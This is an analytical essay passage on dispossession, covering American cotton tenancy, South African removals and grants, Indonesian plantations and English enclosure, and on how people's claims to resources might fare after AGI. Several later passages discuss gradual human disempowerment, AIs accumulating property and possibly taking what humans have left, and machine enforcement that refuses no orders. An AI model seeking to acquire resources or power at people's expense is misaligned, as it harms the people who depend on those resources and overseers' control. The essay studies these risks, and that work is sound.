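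Tenants had little chance of enforcing the contracts. They had no place on the county committees that supervised the program, according to Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program*, and many landlords kept money owed to their tenants. Macmillan's history textbook *The American Promise* quotes a Black sharecropper who received only $75 a year from the subsidies. She explained that the politicians, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords too.

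Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma*, a 1944 study of race relations, suggests that the ban on displacement may have slowed evictions somewhat. The government also began paying tenants directly and raised their share of the payment until it roughly matched their share of the crop. This helped the remaining tenants but gave landlords more reason to evict them. In the example, a planter who could keep the whole payment without evicting anyone would gain nothing from evicting four families. Myrdal reports that many sharecroppers became wage hands, who had no claim to a share of the crop or the payment.

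### The Southern Tenant Farmers' Union

In July 1934, Black and white tenants in eastern Arkansas founded the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union to resist evictions and claim their share of the government money. Black and white workers rarely belonged to the same union in the segregated South. Macmillan's *Casualties in the Countryside* describes evicted Black sharecroppers protesting the AAA's policies.

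The union had some sympathizers in Washington. Early in 1935, lawyers at the AAA concluded that the cotton contract required landlords to keep the same tenants, not just the same number. Cotton planters objected, and Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace overruled the lawyers and approved firing several of them. In Arkansas, planters and local police broke up union meetings and attacked members.

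The union did better that autumn, when its members refused to pick cotton and many planters raised their pay. Like English farm laborers, pickers had some power at harvest because the crop had to be picked on time. Families whose land was already idle lacked this power because planters did not need their labor.

Most of the union's members had no political power either, because poll taxes and literacy tests kept nearly all Black Southerners and many poor white ones from voting. President Franklin Roosevelt needed the support of Southern Democrats in Congress, where a planter's representative might chair a committee that decided whether the president's program went forward.

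### Did cotton workers leave for better jobs?

Workers who were unable to vote could sometimes leave. In *When Coercive Economies Fail*, Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020) studied counties where the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton, had ruined the crop in the early twentieth century. Many Black residents moved away. These counties later had less Ku Klux Klan activity and higher nonwhite voter registration rates than similar counties. The study concludes that whites became less coercive in response to the departures.

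Leaving the land worked best when there were jobs elsewhere. In the early 1930s, when the Agricultural Adjustment Administration began paying owners to cut their acreage, cities no longer had jobs for large numbers of rural migrants, so evicted tenants had very little to fall back on. Factories began hiring again during the Second World War, and millions of people left the cotton fields over the next two decades.

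Economists disagree about whether better jobs drew these workers away or planters stopped needing them. Peterson and Kislev attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21 percent to machines. Holley later put the shares at 60 and 40 percent. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, used better data from 12 states for 1949 to 1964 and found instead that falling demand for pickers' labor mattered more than factory wages, though the wages did attract some pickers.

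The fall in pickers' pay supports Grove and Heinicke. The piece rate for picking fell by 31 percent after inflation, about twice as much as the price of cotton. If pickers had mainly left for better jobs, planters would have had to pay more to keep the rest. Machines were only part of the reason pay fell. The government was again paying farmers to plant less, and in 1958 one program alone took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 percent of the area planted two years earlier.

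Even though pay fell, factory jobs may have drawn away more workers than the machines displaced. The acreage programs and cheaper cotton also reduced demand for labor, which could explain the lower pay. Workers who left for higher-paid jobs in Chicago probably gained, but others lost their picking work and stayed nearby or moved to small Southern towns. The federal government had subsidized the mechanization of cotton, but proposals to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move failed.

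### Removals from South African farms

In South Africa, many Black families lived on white-owned farms under a system called labor tenancy. A family typically worked six months of the year for the farmer, with little or no wage, in return for the right to graze animals and grow crops on part of the farm.

The government had already restricted where else they could live. Land laws of 1913 and 1936 allowed Black South Africans, about 70 percent of the population, to own or independently occupy land only in reserves covering 13 percent of the country. *Population relocation and the law* (Haysom and Armstrong, 1984) explains that this suited employers because a mine could pay a migrant worker enough for one person, since his family was supposed to live off the land in a reserve.

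Under apartheid, the policy of racial separation that began in 1948, the government turned the reserves into "homelands" and moved people there in large numbers. From the 1960s it abolished labor tenancy district by district, before banning the practice nationwide in 1979. Former tenants could stay on the farms only as employees. Those who lost their jobs also lost their houses, and officials treated anyone who remained as a squatter.

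The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists, estimated how many people the authorities and landowners had moved between 1960 and 1982:

| Kind of removal | People |
|---|---|
| From white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
| From Black-owned land in white areas, and to consolidate the homelands | 614,000 |
| From towns and cities | 730,000 |
| Under the Group Areas Act, which segregated urban neighborhoods | 834,000 |

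These categories add up to about 3.3 million people, and the project's total was more than 3.5 million. The project expected the government to move another 1.8 million.

Mechanization and the growth of larger farms help explain why farm removals were so common. Farmers evicted people they no longer wanted, including the elderly, the injured and anyone they considered "cheeky". According to Mail & Guardian's *Two million to face forced removal*, at least a million farm laborers in 1985 faced possible eviction once they became too old or sick to work. Government policy also caused removals, because labor control boards made some farmers dismiss workers they would have kept.

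Legal title gave little protection. The people of Mogopa had pooled their money to buy a farm in the Ventersdorp district, partly because they believed owners would be safe from further dispossession, but the government moved them anyway. Black South Africans could not vote for the parliament that made these laws, and the government was making millions of them citizens of nominally independent homelands instead.

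### Evictions after 1994

All adults could vote in the 1994 election, and the new Parliament passed laws in 1996 and 1997 to protect labor tenants and other people living on farms. According to Human Rights Watch, farmers evicted residents in waves, first during the transition to democracy and then as Parliament prepared each law, because they feared that the residents would gain permanent rights.

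A survey by the Nkuzi Development Association and Social Surveys Africa, reported in Mail & Guardian's *One million forced from their land* (2005), estimated that South African farm owners evicted about 940,000 people between 1994 and the end of 2004, or about 85,000 a year. Only 1 percent of the evictions went through a legal process. The Surplus People Project counted about 50,000 people a year for 1960 to 1982, but it used different methods and may have missed families who left farms one at a time. Even so, the vote clearly did not stop farm owners from removing people.

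Nkuzi (2005) cites census figures showing that 2.9 million Black South Africans still lived on farms owned by others in 2001. In July 2005 more than a thousand delegates called for a halt to evictions and for a rule that workers should not lose their homes when they are dismissed. South African Labour Bulletin's *Farm evictions* reported that the government had not acted on any of the delegates' resolutions.

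### The growth of cash grants

Voters did much better at winning cash. South Africa has had very high unemployment throughout its democratic period, with around a third of the workforce out of a job in recent years, and millions of voters therefore have little bargaining power as workers. They now receive one of the largest systems of cash grants in the developing world. Damons (2026), in *Sassa to Spend R290-Billion on Social Grants This Year*, sets out how it has grown:

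| Grant | Recipients, 2006/07 | Recipients, 2026/27 | Monthly payment, 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old age | 2.2 million | 4.2 million | R2,400 |
| Disability | 1.4 million | 1.1 million | R2,400 |
| Child support | 7.9 million | 12.3 million | R580 |
| Social Relief of Distress | None | 8.2 million (projected) | R370 |
| All grants, including others | 12 million | 26.2 million | |

About 40 percent of South Africans now receive a grant, up from a quarter twenty years ago. Spending on grants has risen from 2.8 to 3.6 percent of national income. SASSA (2026), the agency that pays the grants, gives a slightly higher figure of 19.2 million grants, though one person can receive more than one, plus about 8 million people on Social Relief of Distress.

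The vote improved the old-age pension for Black South Africans but did not create it. They had been able to receive it since the 1940s, at much lower rates than white people. The government equalized the rates in 1993, when it knew that Black people would soon vote. Since 2006 the pension and the child support grant have kept up with inflation.

Working-age adults fared worse. Schutters (2026) explains in *Treasury faces major obstacles on road to social grant reform* that nearly all grants are for people with little or no income, and that the system excluded adults of working age until 2020. That year, 26 years into democracy, the government created the Social Relief of Distress grant for unemployed adults as a temporary response to the pandemic. It pays R370 a month, which someone on the minimum wage earns in about 12 hours. Politicians were more generous to people who weren't expected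 to work, as English parishes had been before 1750.

The government has extended the grant several times, most recently until March 2028. President Cyril Ramaphosa announced in 2026 that it would become permanent, but the finance minister did not mention this in his October budget statement, according to GroundUp's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year* (2026). The minister instead emphasized stricter checks on recipients, which the Treasury expects to help reduce the number of people on the other grants from 17.8 million to 17.1 million by 2029/30.

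Recipients have also used the courts. The constitution gives everyone a right to social security, but the state has to provide it only within its available resources. In January 2025 the High Court struck down the grant's income limit, its value and some of its rules about what counts as income. The government challenged this ruling in the Supreme Court of Appeal. The judges there listened to both sides in August 2026 but had not decided the case when GroundUp reported on it that October. If the government loses, 3 million to 13 million more people could qualify, and the Treasury thinks the yearly cost could double to R74 billion.

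South Africa therefore provides fairly strong evidence that people with little power as workers can win transfers through the vote and keep them for decades. English laborers, who couldn't vote, lost much of their relief within a few years of 1834, while no South African government since 1994 has tried to make a similar cut. But the payments have stayed small. SAnews' *Social grants remain central as Social Development tables R302bn budget* reports that the minister responsible for grants admits child support is below the food poverty line, the cost of enough food for one person. Recipients have also had help from people with jobs. Trade unions marched in October 2026 for the Social Relief of Distress grant to rise with prices.

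### A rightful share

The anthropologist James Ferguson used southern Africa's grants to rethink what people are owed when nobody wants to hire them. His book *Give a Man a Fish* (2015) takes its title from the saying that it is better to teach a man to fish. Ferguson objects that the fishing industry may already have all the workers it needs. In that case, training another fisherman would leave him just as poor as before, and the problem would be how to distribute the fish.

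Ferguson proposes that people receive a "rightful share" of their country's wealth because they belong to the country. Children can inherit from their family without having worked for the inheritance, and shareholders can collect dividends without working for the company. He argues that a country's minerals, and the wealth that earlier generations built up, could similarly belong to everyone. A payment from this wealth would be neither charity nor a wage. Spence and Paine made similar arguments about land, but Ferguson applies his to other wealth too.

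South Africa's grants only partly fit this description. Almost every recipient has to prove that they are poor, which a shareholder does not have to do. Campaigners have called for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, since the early 2000s, but the government has so far only worked on policy drafts and cost estimates. A share based on membership also raises the question of who counts as a member. South African mines and farms have long employed migrants from neighboring countries, who helped create the wealth but might not receive any of it.

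### When investors want only the land

The anthropologist Tania Li studies people who lose their land to large plantations, mainly in Indonesia. Li (2011), in *Centering labor in the land grab debate*, examines a World Bank report that presented large farm investments as a way to reduce poverty, partly by creating jobs. The report's own figures show how few jobs some crops create:

| Crop | Jobs per 1,000 hectares |
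|---|---|
| Grain | 10 |
| Soy | 18 |
| Plantation forestry | 20 |
| Sugar | about 150 |
| Oil palm and rubber | 300–400 |

Li thinks the estimate for oil palm is too high. Field studies suggest that an established plantation employs one worker for every four to ten hectares, or 100 to 250 workers per 1,000 hectares.

In Sambas, a district of Indonesian Borneo, small farms provided work for far more people per hectare than oil palm plantations did. In 2006, 15 oil palm companies there held 199,200 hectares and employed 1,944 people, about one for every 100 hectares. Small farms growing other crops covered 80,000 hectares and supported 207,350 people. Leaving out children, Li estimates that this was roughly one working adult per hectare.

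These figures exaggerate the difference because the companies had not yet planted much of their land. At Li's rate for an established plantation, it would have employed between 20,000 and 50,000 people if they had planted all of it. Small farms at the Sambas rate would have supported nearly 200,000 working adults on the same land. (A plantation worker might still earn more than some small farmers, although the World Bank's comparisons for sugar, maize and oil palm found that people farming their own land earned several times as much as wage workers.)

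Local people often miss out even on the jobs that exist. Plantations in Southeast Asia have brought in workers from elsewhere since colonial times. Migrants who owe the company money and have nowhere else to live are much less able to refuse low pay than villagers who still have a little land. Li argues that a plantation does best when it is surrounded by poor people who need work but whom it has no duty to support.

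In 2009 Li visited two oil palm projects in Sulawesi where villagers were supposed to share in the profits. In Morowali the villagers controlled their own two-hectare plots, sold the fruit to the company and made about 4 to 5 million rupiah a month. They paid the neighbors they hired twice the minimum wage, which forced the company to offer its own workers better terms. In Buol the company managed all the land as one block and paid each participant a dividend of 350,000 rupiah, less than a tenth as much. It did not show the villagers any accounts, and they had no idea whether the payment would rise and no way to make the company raise it. Buol also had poorer land and roads, which may explain some of the difference in income.

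Li thinks many people would gladly leave small farms for a steady job in a city, as some cotton workers had done, but much of Asia and Africa has far too few such jobs. Li therefore opposes taking land from rural people unless they can get decent work or a basic income paid for by the new ventures. Until then, even a tiny plot can feed a family when other work fails.

An earlier article, *To Make Live or Let Die?* (Li 2009), asks who will keep people alive when nobody profits from their labor, and contrasts India with Indonesia. In India, a coalition of activists, lawyers and rural organizations campaigned for a "right to food". In 2001 they went to the Supreme Court, arguing that people were starving while the government's grain stores were full. The court ordered states to provide cooked school meals, and a 2005 law promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid public work a year.

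Indonesia also had a powerful rural movement in the early 1960s, when the Communist Party and its peasant organization had millions of members and pressed for land reform, sometimes by occupying land. In 1965 and 1966 the army and its allies killed at least several hundred thousand people and destroyed both organizations. For the next three decades General Suharto's government treated rural protest as a revival of communism. Li argues that this left people who lost their land with almost nobody to defend them.

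Comparing India and Indonesia cannot settle how much organization matters, because the two countries differ in many other ways. India was a democracy for nearly all of this period, and its activists could turn to independent courts. Indonesia has held free elections since 1999 and now has cash transfers of its own, so the effects of the massacre were not permanent. But Suharto did not fall until more than thirty years after the killings, and by then plantation companies had taken over large areas of land that villagers had used.

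## How far does the comparison with AGI hold?

So far, AI has made it harder to get hired but has not put large numbers of people out of work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that AI's effects in the United States may be showing up as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that since late 2022 US unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are not leaving their jobs any faster, but those without a job take longer to find one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026.

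Employers still depend on human labor, so the comparison with enclosure is about a possible future. It assumes that people's claims to resources depend partly on others needing their labor, that AGI would end that need, and that whoever controlled production would then gain by narrowing those claims.

### Do claims depend on being needed?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also cannot function without people, so they have a reason to keep the public educated, healthy and willing to cooperate. A government needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

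Oil-rich countries provide a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing the public. Some writers on AI expect AGI to work like oil, giving governments and companies an income that does not depend on anyone's education or employment. But governments with oil have behaved very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Neither ruler needed his subjects' taxes, which allowed neglect but did not make it inevitable.

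Rich countries also support millions of pensioners and disabled people who will never work again. English parishes did the same on a smaller scale before 1750. So people can have a secure claim to resources without being useful to an employer.

But pensioners have other advantages. They vote, many paid into the system for decades, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, the AI writer Guive Assadi similarly argues that anyone who plans to retire has reason to oppose a rule that people who do not work should not eat. He does not want to rely heavily on this example, because people have special norms about the old.

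After AGI, the people paying for support would be the owners of AI companies and equipment, few of whom would expect to live on a state benefit themselves. The people receiving it would include most adults of working age, whom governments have treated less generously than the old. South Africa's grant for unemployed adults, for example, is a small fraction of its old-age pension. The first premise therefore holds only if it says that people's claims depend partly on being needed, because they also depend on expectations, votes and family ties.

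### Would AGI end the need for labor?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues for the second premise. It defines capital as everything productive except labor, such as tools, buildings and machines. In the past, production required both capital and labor. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as hammers became plentiful, each one earned its owner less and the people able to use them earned more. This is why rich people could keep accumulating capital without taking an ever larger share of income. In developed countries, capital's share has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent.

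Suppose it takes one robot and one person to make a product, and there are 100 people and 200 robots. Half the robots stand idle, so their owners compete for workers, and nearly all of the income goes to wages. Then robots improve until a second robot can do the person's part. Nobody will now pay a worker more than a robot earns, which is half a product:

| | Output | Wage per person | Labor's share of income |
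|---|---|---|---|
| People are necessary, 200 robots | 100 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| Robots can replace people, 200 robots | 150 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Robots can replace people, 2,000 robots | 1,050 | 0.5 | 5% |

As robots multiply, labor's share approaches zero and capital's approaches 100 percent. The wage in the example stops falling at 0.5 only because a person can still do as much as a robot. It would fall further if robots became better or cheaper than people. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities more expensive. Highland tenants lost their land in a similar way, because sheep farmers could pay more for it.

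Past automation did not have this result, because people moved into new kinds of work. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that this may not happen again. Industrial machines took over physical tasks that humans were not especially good at, and people moved into work that required intelligence. AI competes for that work too, and there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder".

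Another objection is that customers will always want people to do certain jobs. Most parents, for example, would probably prefer a human teacher. But parents without wages could not pay one, and a government that no longer needed skilled workers would have less reason to fund schools.

Trammell and Patel accept that the outcome depends on whether people remain essential for anything important. If some valuable goods still require human labor, spending could shift toward them as everything else becomes cheap, and labor's share of income might rise. The second premise is therefore a claim about very advanced AI and robotics. AI that could do most jobs, but not all, might have the opposite effect.

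Good wages would not show that workers were safe, however. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over one task after another. Wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, but collapse before AI can do the last of them. The value that Hebridean landlords got from their tenants' kelp work collapsed in a similar way.

### Who would gain from narrowing people's claims?

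Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most tax revenue came from AI, governments would lose less by taking away people's rights or ignoring voters. Competition between countries could make this worse, because one country might build more AI with the money that another spent on its public. Carvalho adds that economic and political elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education. Owners could benefit even if total output fell, as in the worked example of enclosure.

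Assadi disagrees in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 US states do not seize everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. He points to Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917 and industrial output fell by 80 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time. On this view, property is a rule that lets people coordinate, and breaking it threatens every owner. Assadi is mainly concerned with AIs robbing humans, and he argues that AIs with property of their own would have the same reason to respect the rule.

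Enclosure is a hard case for this argument. Parliament ended the common rights of whole villages thousands of times, yet landowners did not fear for their own estates and kept investing in them. They could feel safe because the law treated a freehold as property but not a laborer's habit of grazing a cow on the waste, so Parliament could end the grazing without casting doubt on freeholds.

Daniel Filan raised much the same problem when he interviewed Assadi for AXRP. He asked why AIs would not just take property from people who produced nothing and leave everyone else's alone. Assadi replied that today's most capable AIs would expect newer ones to overtake them. If today's AIs helped to establish that useless owners could lose everything, they would eventually be at risk too.

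This works only if owners can imagine being in the victims' position. English landowners had little reason to fear becoming squatters. In South Africa, the division was even clearer because it was based on race. The government removed Black communities from farms they had legally bought, yet white farmers' titles remained secure for decades. AIs might separate themselves from humans in a similar way, or rich people might separate themselves from everyone else. Assadi thinks a division into humans and AIs is unlikely unless people deny AIs any rights. He may be right, but the South African case shows that owners can protect property for some people and not for others.

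Assadi also accepts that taking part of someone's property can be economically rational. His example is Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native Americans, under which tribes would learn modern farming, keep perhaps a tenth of their land, and give up the rest in a partly forced sale. He does not say the plan was just. Enclosure was closer to this plan than to the Russian confiscations, so his argument is much stronger against seizing everything people own than against a gradual, legal narrowing of weaker claims.

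But enclosure also supports part of his case, because commissioners did compensate people who could prove a right. Someone who owns shares after AGI would resemble a freeholder, while someone who depends on a job or a benefit would be more like a family that had been allowed to graze a cow but had no legal right to.

### Did later growth make up for the losses?

People who debate the future of AI sometimes cite enclosure as a case in which an elite made others poor while the economy carried on. The usual reply is that England later led the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised living standards for every class. Enclosure helped produce more food, and far more people gained than lost. Critics answer that most of the gains went to other people, much later, and that many who lost their land stayed poor until they died.

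Both sides are partly right, but the first gives enclosure too much credit. Heldring and colleagues' figures imply a modest rise in wheat yields for an average parish, which can explain only a small part of England's later growth. England could also have grown the same food if the new owners had compensated everyone who used the land, so the gain does not justify how the losses were distributed.

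Faster growth would also shorten the time people need to recover from a loss of income. A family whose income has halved would need about 70 years to recover if its income then grew by 1 percent a year, but less than four years if AGI raised that growth to 20 percent. Farm laborers in the grain-growing south waited longer than the 1 percent calculation suggests, because their real wages were still falling in the late eighteenth century.

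This would help only if the family's income grew with the economy. English workers eventually shared in growth because factories needed their labor. After AGI, people would need some other link to growth, such as property or a payment from the state. Counting winners and losers also becomes harder if AIs can count as winners, because a trillion prosperous AIs and a few rich humans would outnumber everyone else even if most people lost out.

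### What would be different this time?

| | English villagers | People after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | At most 3 percent of people before 1832 | Most adults in democracies |
| Formal property | Few laborers had any right to land | Many people own a home, shares or a pension |
| Output | Somewhat better harvests | Possibly many times higher |
| Other work | Factories and growing towns | Perhaps very little |
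| Enforcement | Constables, soldiers and juries | Possibly machines |
| The main asset | Land, which cannot move | Equipment that owners can build in another country |
| The owners | People | People, and perhaps AIs |

Votes, property and higher output all put people in a better position than the commoners. The other differences mostly make their position worse.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. South Africa's grants also show that voters with little power as workers can win payments and keep them. But AGI might let an elite take the vote back, or leave the poor unable to threaten a revolution, and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory assumes neither happens.

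Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. Future technology might let many people do great damage, for example with an engineered virus, and they hope society could find a much safer way to keep this kind of power widely shared. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi sides with Kulveit's objection that humans' share of useful military power would also fall to zero. Even if Trammell and Patel are right, a public that relied on such threats would be in a dangerous position.

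Formal property is common but very unequally distributed. About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and in 2022 about 42 percent owned no stocks. Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. A cheap house gives its owner somewhere to live but no share in the profits from automation. The owner would be a little like the cottager who received two acres at enclosure but lost the use of the common.

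Trammell and Patel also estimate how this would affect inequality, using the Gini coefficient, on which 1 is complete inequality. The coefficient for US incomes before redistribution is now 0.42. It would rise to about 0.75 if all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of capital. The real figure would probably be higher, because poorer people own houses and richer people own companies. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

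Much higher output would make it cheap to support everyone. Paying each person $24,000 a year would take 30 percent of output if output were $80,000 per person, but only 3 percent if it were $800,000. Zvi agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, if someone could still make the owners pay it. English history suggests that a low cost would not be enough to protect this support. Poor relief cost less than 3 percent of national income even at its peak, and Parliament still cut it in 1834.

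The most serious difference is probably the availability of other work. Between 1700 and 1840, the share of British men working in agriculture fell from 61 to 29 percent, while the share in industry rose from about 19 to 47 percent, according to figures Carvalho cites. Cotton workers in the American South could also move to cities with factories. If AGI could do both the old jobs and the new ones, people who lost their work would have no similar alternative.

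Enforcement might also need fewer people. The authorities at Otmoor could not rely on local constables, and guarding Charles Boycott's harvest cost far more than the crops were worth. Protesters gained time or concessions partly because owners needed many other people to enforce their claims. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it early, using police and military machines that would not refuse orders. Assadi points out that weaker groups, such as insurgents, have often made conflict damaging for stronger ones, but he admits that AIs might be much better at security.

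Landowners could not take their estates abroad to avoid a tax or a hostile law. Owners of AI equipment cannot easily move a factory either, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investments earn 5 percent a year, an investor who redirects new investment to a low-tax country takes around a decade to hold twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one. If investments earn 100 percent, it takes a year.

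Finally, AIs might own the assets themselves. The history of enclosure has no parallel to this, since the sheep that replaced Highland tenants never owned the land. Assadi wants AIs with lasting goals to be able to earn wages and hold property, so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal, but they assume that AIs would want to hire people. Assadi does not assume this, and he expects AIs to end up controlling most property, with humans living on what they still own. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at about 5 to 10 percent if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Zvi thinks AIs might at some point agree to respect one another's property and take what humans had left.

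### Aristocrats and colonized peoples

Some people hope that humans could live comfortably on income from AI companies, like aristocrats living on rent. But English landowners, who held most of the country's capital and controlled Parliament in the eighteenth century, lost most of their economic and political power within two hundred years. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and owning farmland did not automatically bring a share in them. Industrialists understood their businesses far better than landowners did, so they could keep much of the profit.

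If newcomers take only 5 percent of the original owners' remaining share each year, the owners will have less than half of their original share after 14 years. They could still be richer than before if the economy grew quickly enough. Many descendants of the British aristocracy are wealthy today, and Irish landlords received full price plus a bonus when their tenants bought them out. French and Russian nobles often fared much worse.

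Trammell and Patel expect the opposite. They think nearly everything will eventually go to the people who are richest when AI replaces labor and who then save the most. In the past, new entrepreneurs overtook old families. But if the old families owned the AIs that became the new entrepreneurs, they would get the new fortunes too. Whether the aristocracy is a good comparison therefore depends partly on whether AIs could own what they earned.

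The comparison with aristocrats applies to people who start with substantial capital. It has little relevance to the quarter of Americans who have none, whose position is closer to that of landless laborers. Humanity could also go through both changes, with people who live on wages losing their income first and human owners losing ground to AIs later.

Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome, which he considers unlikely, is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. In his scenario, a few AI companies control much of the world economy, and elites no longer depend on other people for labor, ideas or military strength. People also stop learning difficult skills, because AI will always do better and they have fewer successful people to imitate. They become less productive and therefore even easier to replace. The colonial precedent captures something that enclosure does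 not, since colonized peoples often lost their institutions and way of life as well as their land.

Assadi argues that conquest has rarely meant taking everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and Indian royal houses such as Hyderabad's kept lands under British rule. He also describes a Mongol plan to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the Mongols to let the Chinese keep working and to tax them instead.

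These examples support the first premise as much as they support Assadi. The Mongols spared people whose work they could tax, and the Spanish kept local nobles in place because that made Mexico easier to govern. When settlers wanted land and had little use for the people on it, as in much of North America, they took far more. Assadi's clearest case of total expropriation is Tasmania, where colonists killed many of the inhabitants and sent the survivors to a penal colony. He stresses that the Tasmanians had much simpler technology than the British and no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. The colonial comparison is weakest in that people after AGI would at least begin within the same legal system as the owners of AI.

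### The claim that AI encloses knowledge

Some critics use the word "enclosure" for what AI companies do with books, research and websites. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, argues that these companies turn knowledge that people created together into private wealth. He also thinks AI threatens the way people produce shared knowledge, because journals, Wikipedia and open-source projects now have to deal with large numbers of poor AI-generated contributions.

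Williams compares training AI on published text to land enclosure, but acknowledges that the mechanics differ because the original material remains where it was. When a landowner fenced a common, a villager's cow could no longer graze there, but everyone can still read an article after a company trains a model on it. This comparison is separate from the argument about labor, because AI companies could pay for every text they used and still make human labor unnecessary, or they could copy everything for free while people kept their jobs.

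Compensation has followed a pattern familiar from enclosure, though. Williams estimates that the people who created this knowledge are getting back money in the low billions of dollars, most of it from a settlement of about $1.5 billion over books that the AI company Anthropic had used. Authors with a legal claim to a book could receive part of the settlement, but people who had spent years answering questions on public forums or editing Wikipedia had no such claim.

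## Which safeguards could protect claims to resources after AGI?

Proposals for sharing income after AGI differ mainly in how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. Trammell and Ho (2026), who work at the research group Epoch AI, rank five possibilities from least control to most in *Controlling the capital after AGI*.

### Five ways to share the income

Imagine a country of 100 people in which five own all the automated companies. The companies earn $10 million a year, and everyone is supposed to receive $20,000 of it. These payments total $2 million, a fifth of the earnings.

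With philanthropy, the five owners give the money away. Trammell and Ho describe a version in which the owners need each other's cooperation and would stop dealing with anyone who stopped giving. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement, because the owners could agree to end it.

With a universal basic income, the government taxes the companies and pays everyone in cash. An ordinary law could reduce or abolish the payment. (Universal basic services would provide food, housing and other necessities free of charge, and a government could cut them in the same way.)

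With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns a fifth of the shares and pays out the dividends. It can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. But the politicians in charge of the fund could spend the money on something else.

With universal basic capital, each person owns 0.2 percent of the shares and receives the dividends directly. To stop the payments, a government would have to confiscate or heavily tax the property of 100 people.

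The strongest version of universal basic capital that Trammell and Ho describe has "kill switches". Each person gets particular machines and a device to direct, shut down or even destroy them. They admit that this might sound cartoonish and that doing it badly would be extremely dangerous, but they include it to show how far control could go.

### Is a cash payment secure enough?

The case for stronger control starts from the history of democracy. Industrial workers lived in cities and could usually read, which helped them organize large strikes if the government ignored them. A strike would achieve little if robots did all the work. People living on a basic income would then depend on a government that no longer needed their labor, and on companies continuing to obey that government.

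Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people whose labor earns little. They also explain that each rich person might keep paying taxes because courts funded by the others' taxes would punish anyone who cheated and force them to pay.

This explains why one rich person can't easily escape a tax, but not why rich people as a group would keep the tax if they could get it repealed. Trammell and Ho recognize that the same reasoning could support relying on philanthropy, and understand why people might want a stronger guarantee.

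Even so, the government could pay cash and let people buy shares if they wanted more security. But people who are used to living on wages might save too little, and small investors often can't buy into private companies, while a large public fund could. Trammell and Ho also point out that widespread ownership protects everyone by making it harder for a few people to dominate the rest. This is the best reason for giving people capital directly. Someone who spends the whole payment still benefits when others own shares, so too few people might buy them.

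### Four questions to ask of each proposal

Earlier attempts to protect people's claims suggest four questions:

- Can an individual enforce the claim? English laborers had no way to do so when Parliament made poor relief harsher in 1834.
- Does it grow with output? South Africa's pension and child support grant have kept up with prices since 2006, but nothing ties them to national income.
- Can holders sell it or borrow against it? Many Native American families lost their allotments to buyers and lenders.
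- Can holders defend it without withholding labor? Irish tenants did this by refusing to pay rent.

| Proposal | Can an individual enforce it? | Does it grow with output? | Can holders sell it or borrow against it? | How could they defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | No | Only if donors want it to | No | Public criticism |
| Universal basic income | Yes, until the law changes | Only if the law makes it a share of output | They could borrow, unless the law forbids it | Elections |
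| Sovereign wealth fund | Only if the law guarantees a dividend | Yes, if the fund owns the right assets | Usually not, but the government might spend the money | Elections |
| Universal basic capital | Yes, as property | Yes, if their companies do well | Yes, unless the law forbids it | Elections, lawsuits and shareholder votes |
| The same, with kill switches | Yes, as property | Yes, if their machines stay useful | Yes, unless the law forbids it | All of these, and shutting machines down |

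Universal basic capital does well on most of these questions, but its weakness is that people can sell their shares. Trammell and Patel warn that after full automation, a family that spent its capital could probably never earn it back. They think the law might have to limit how quickly people can spend what they own. A legislature could later remove such a limit, as Congress did when it let officials end the trust on an allotment early.

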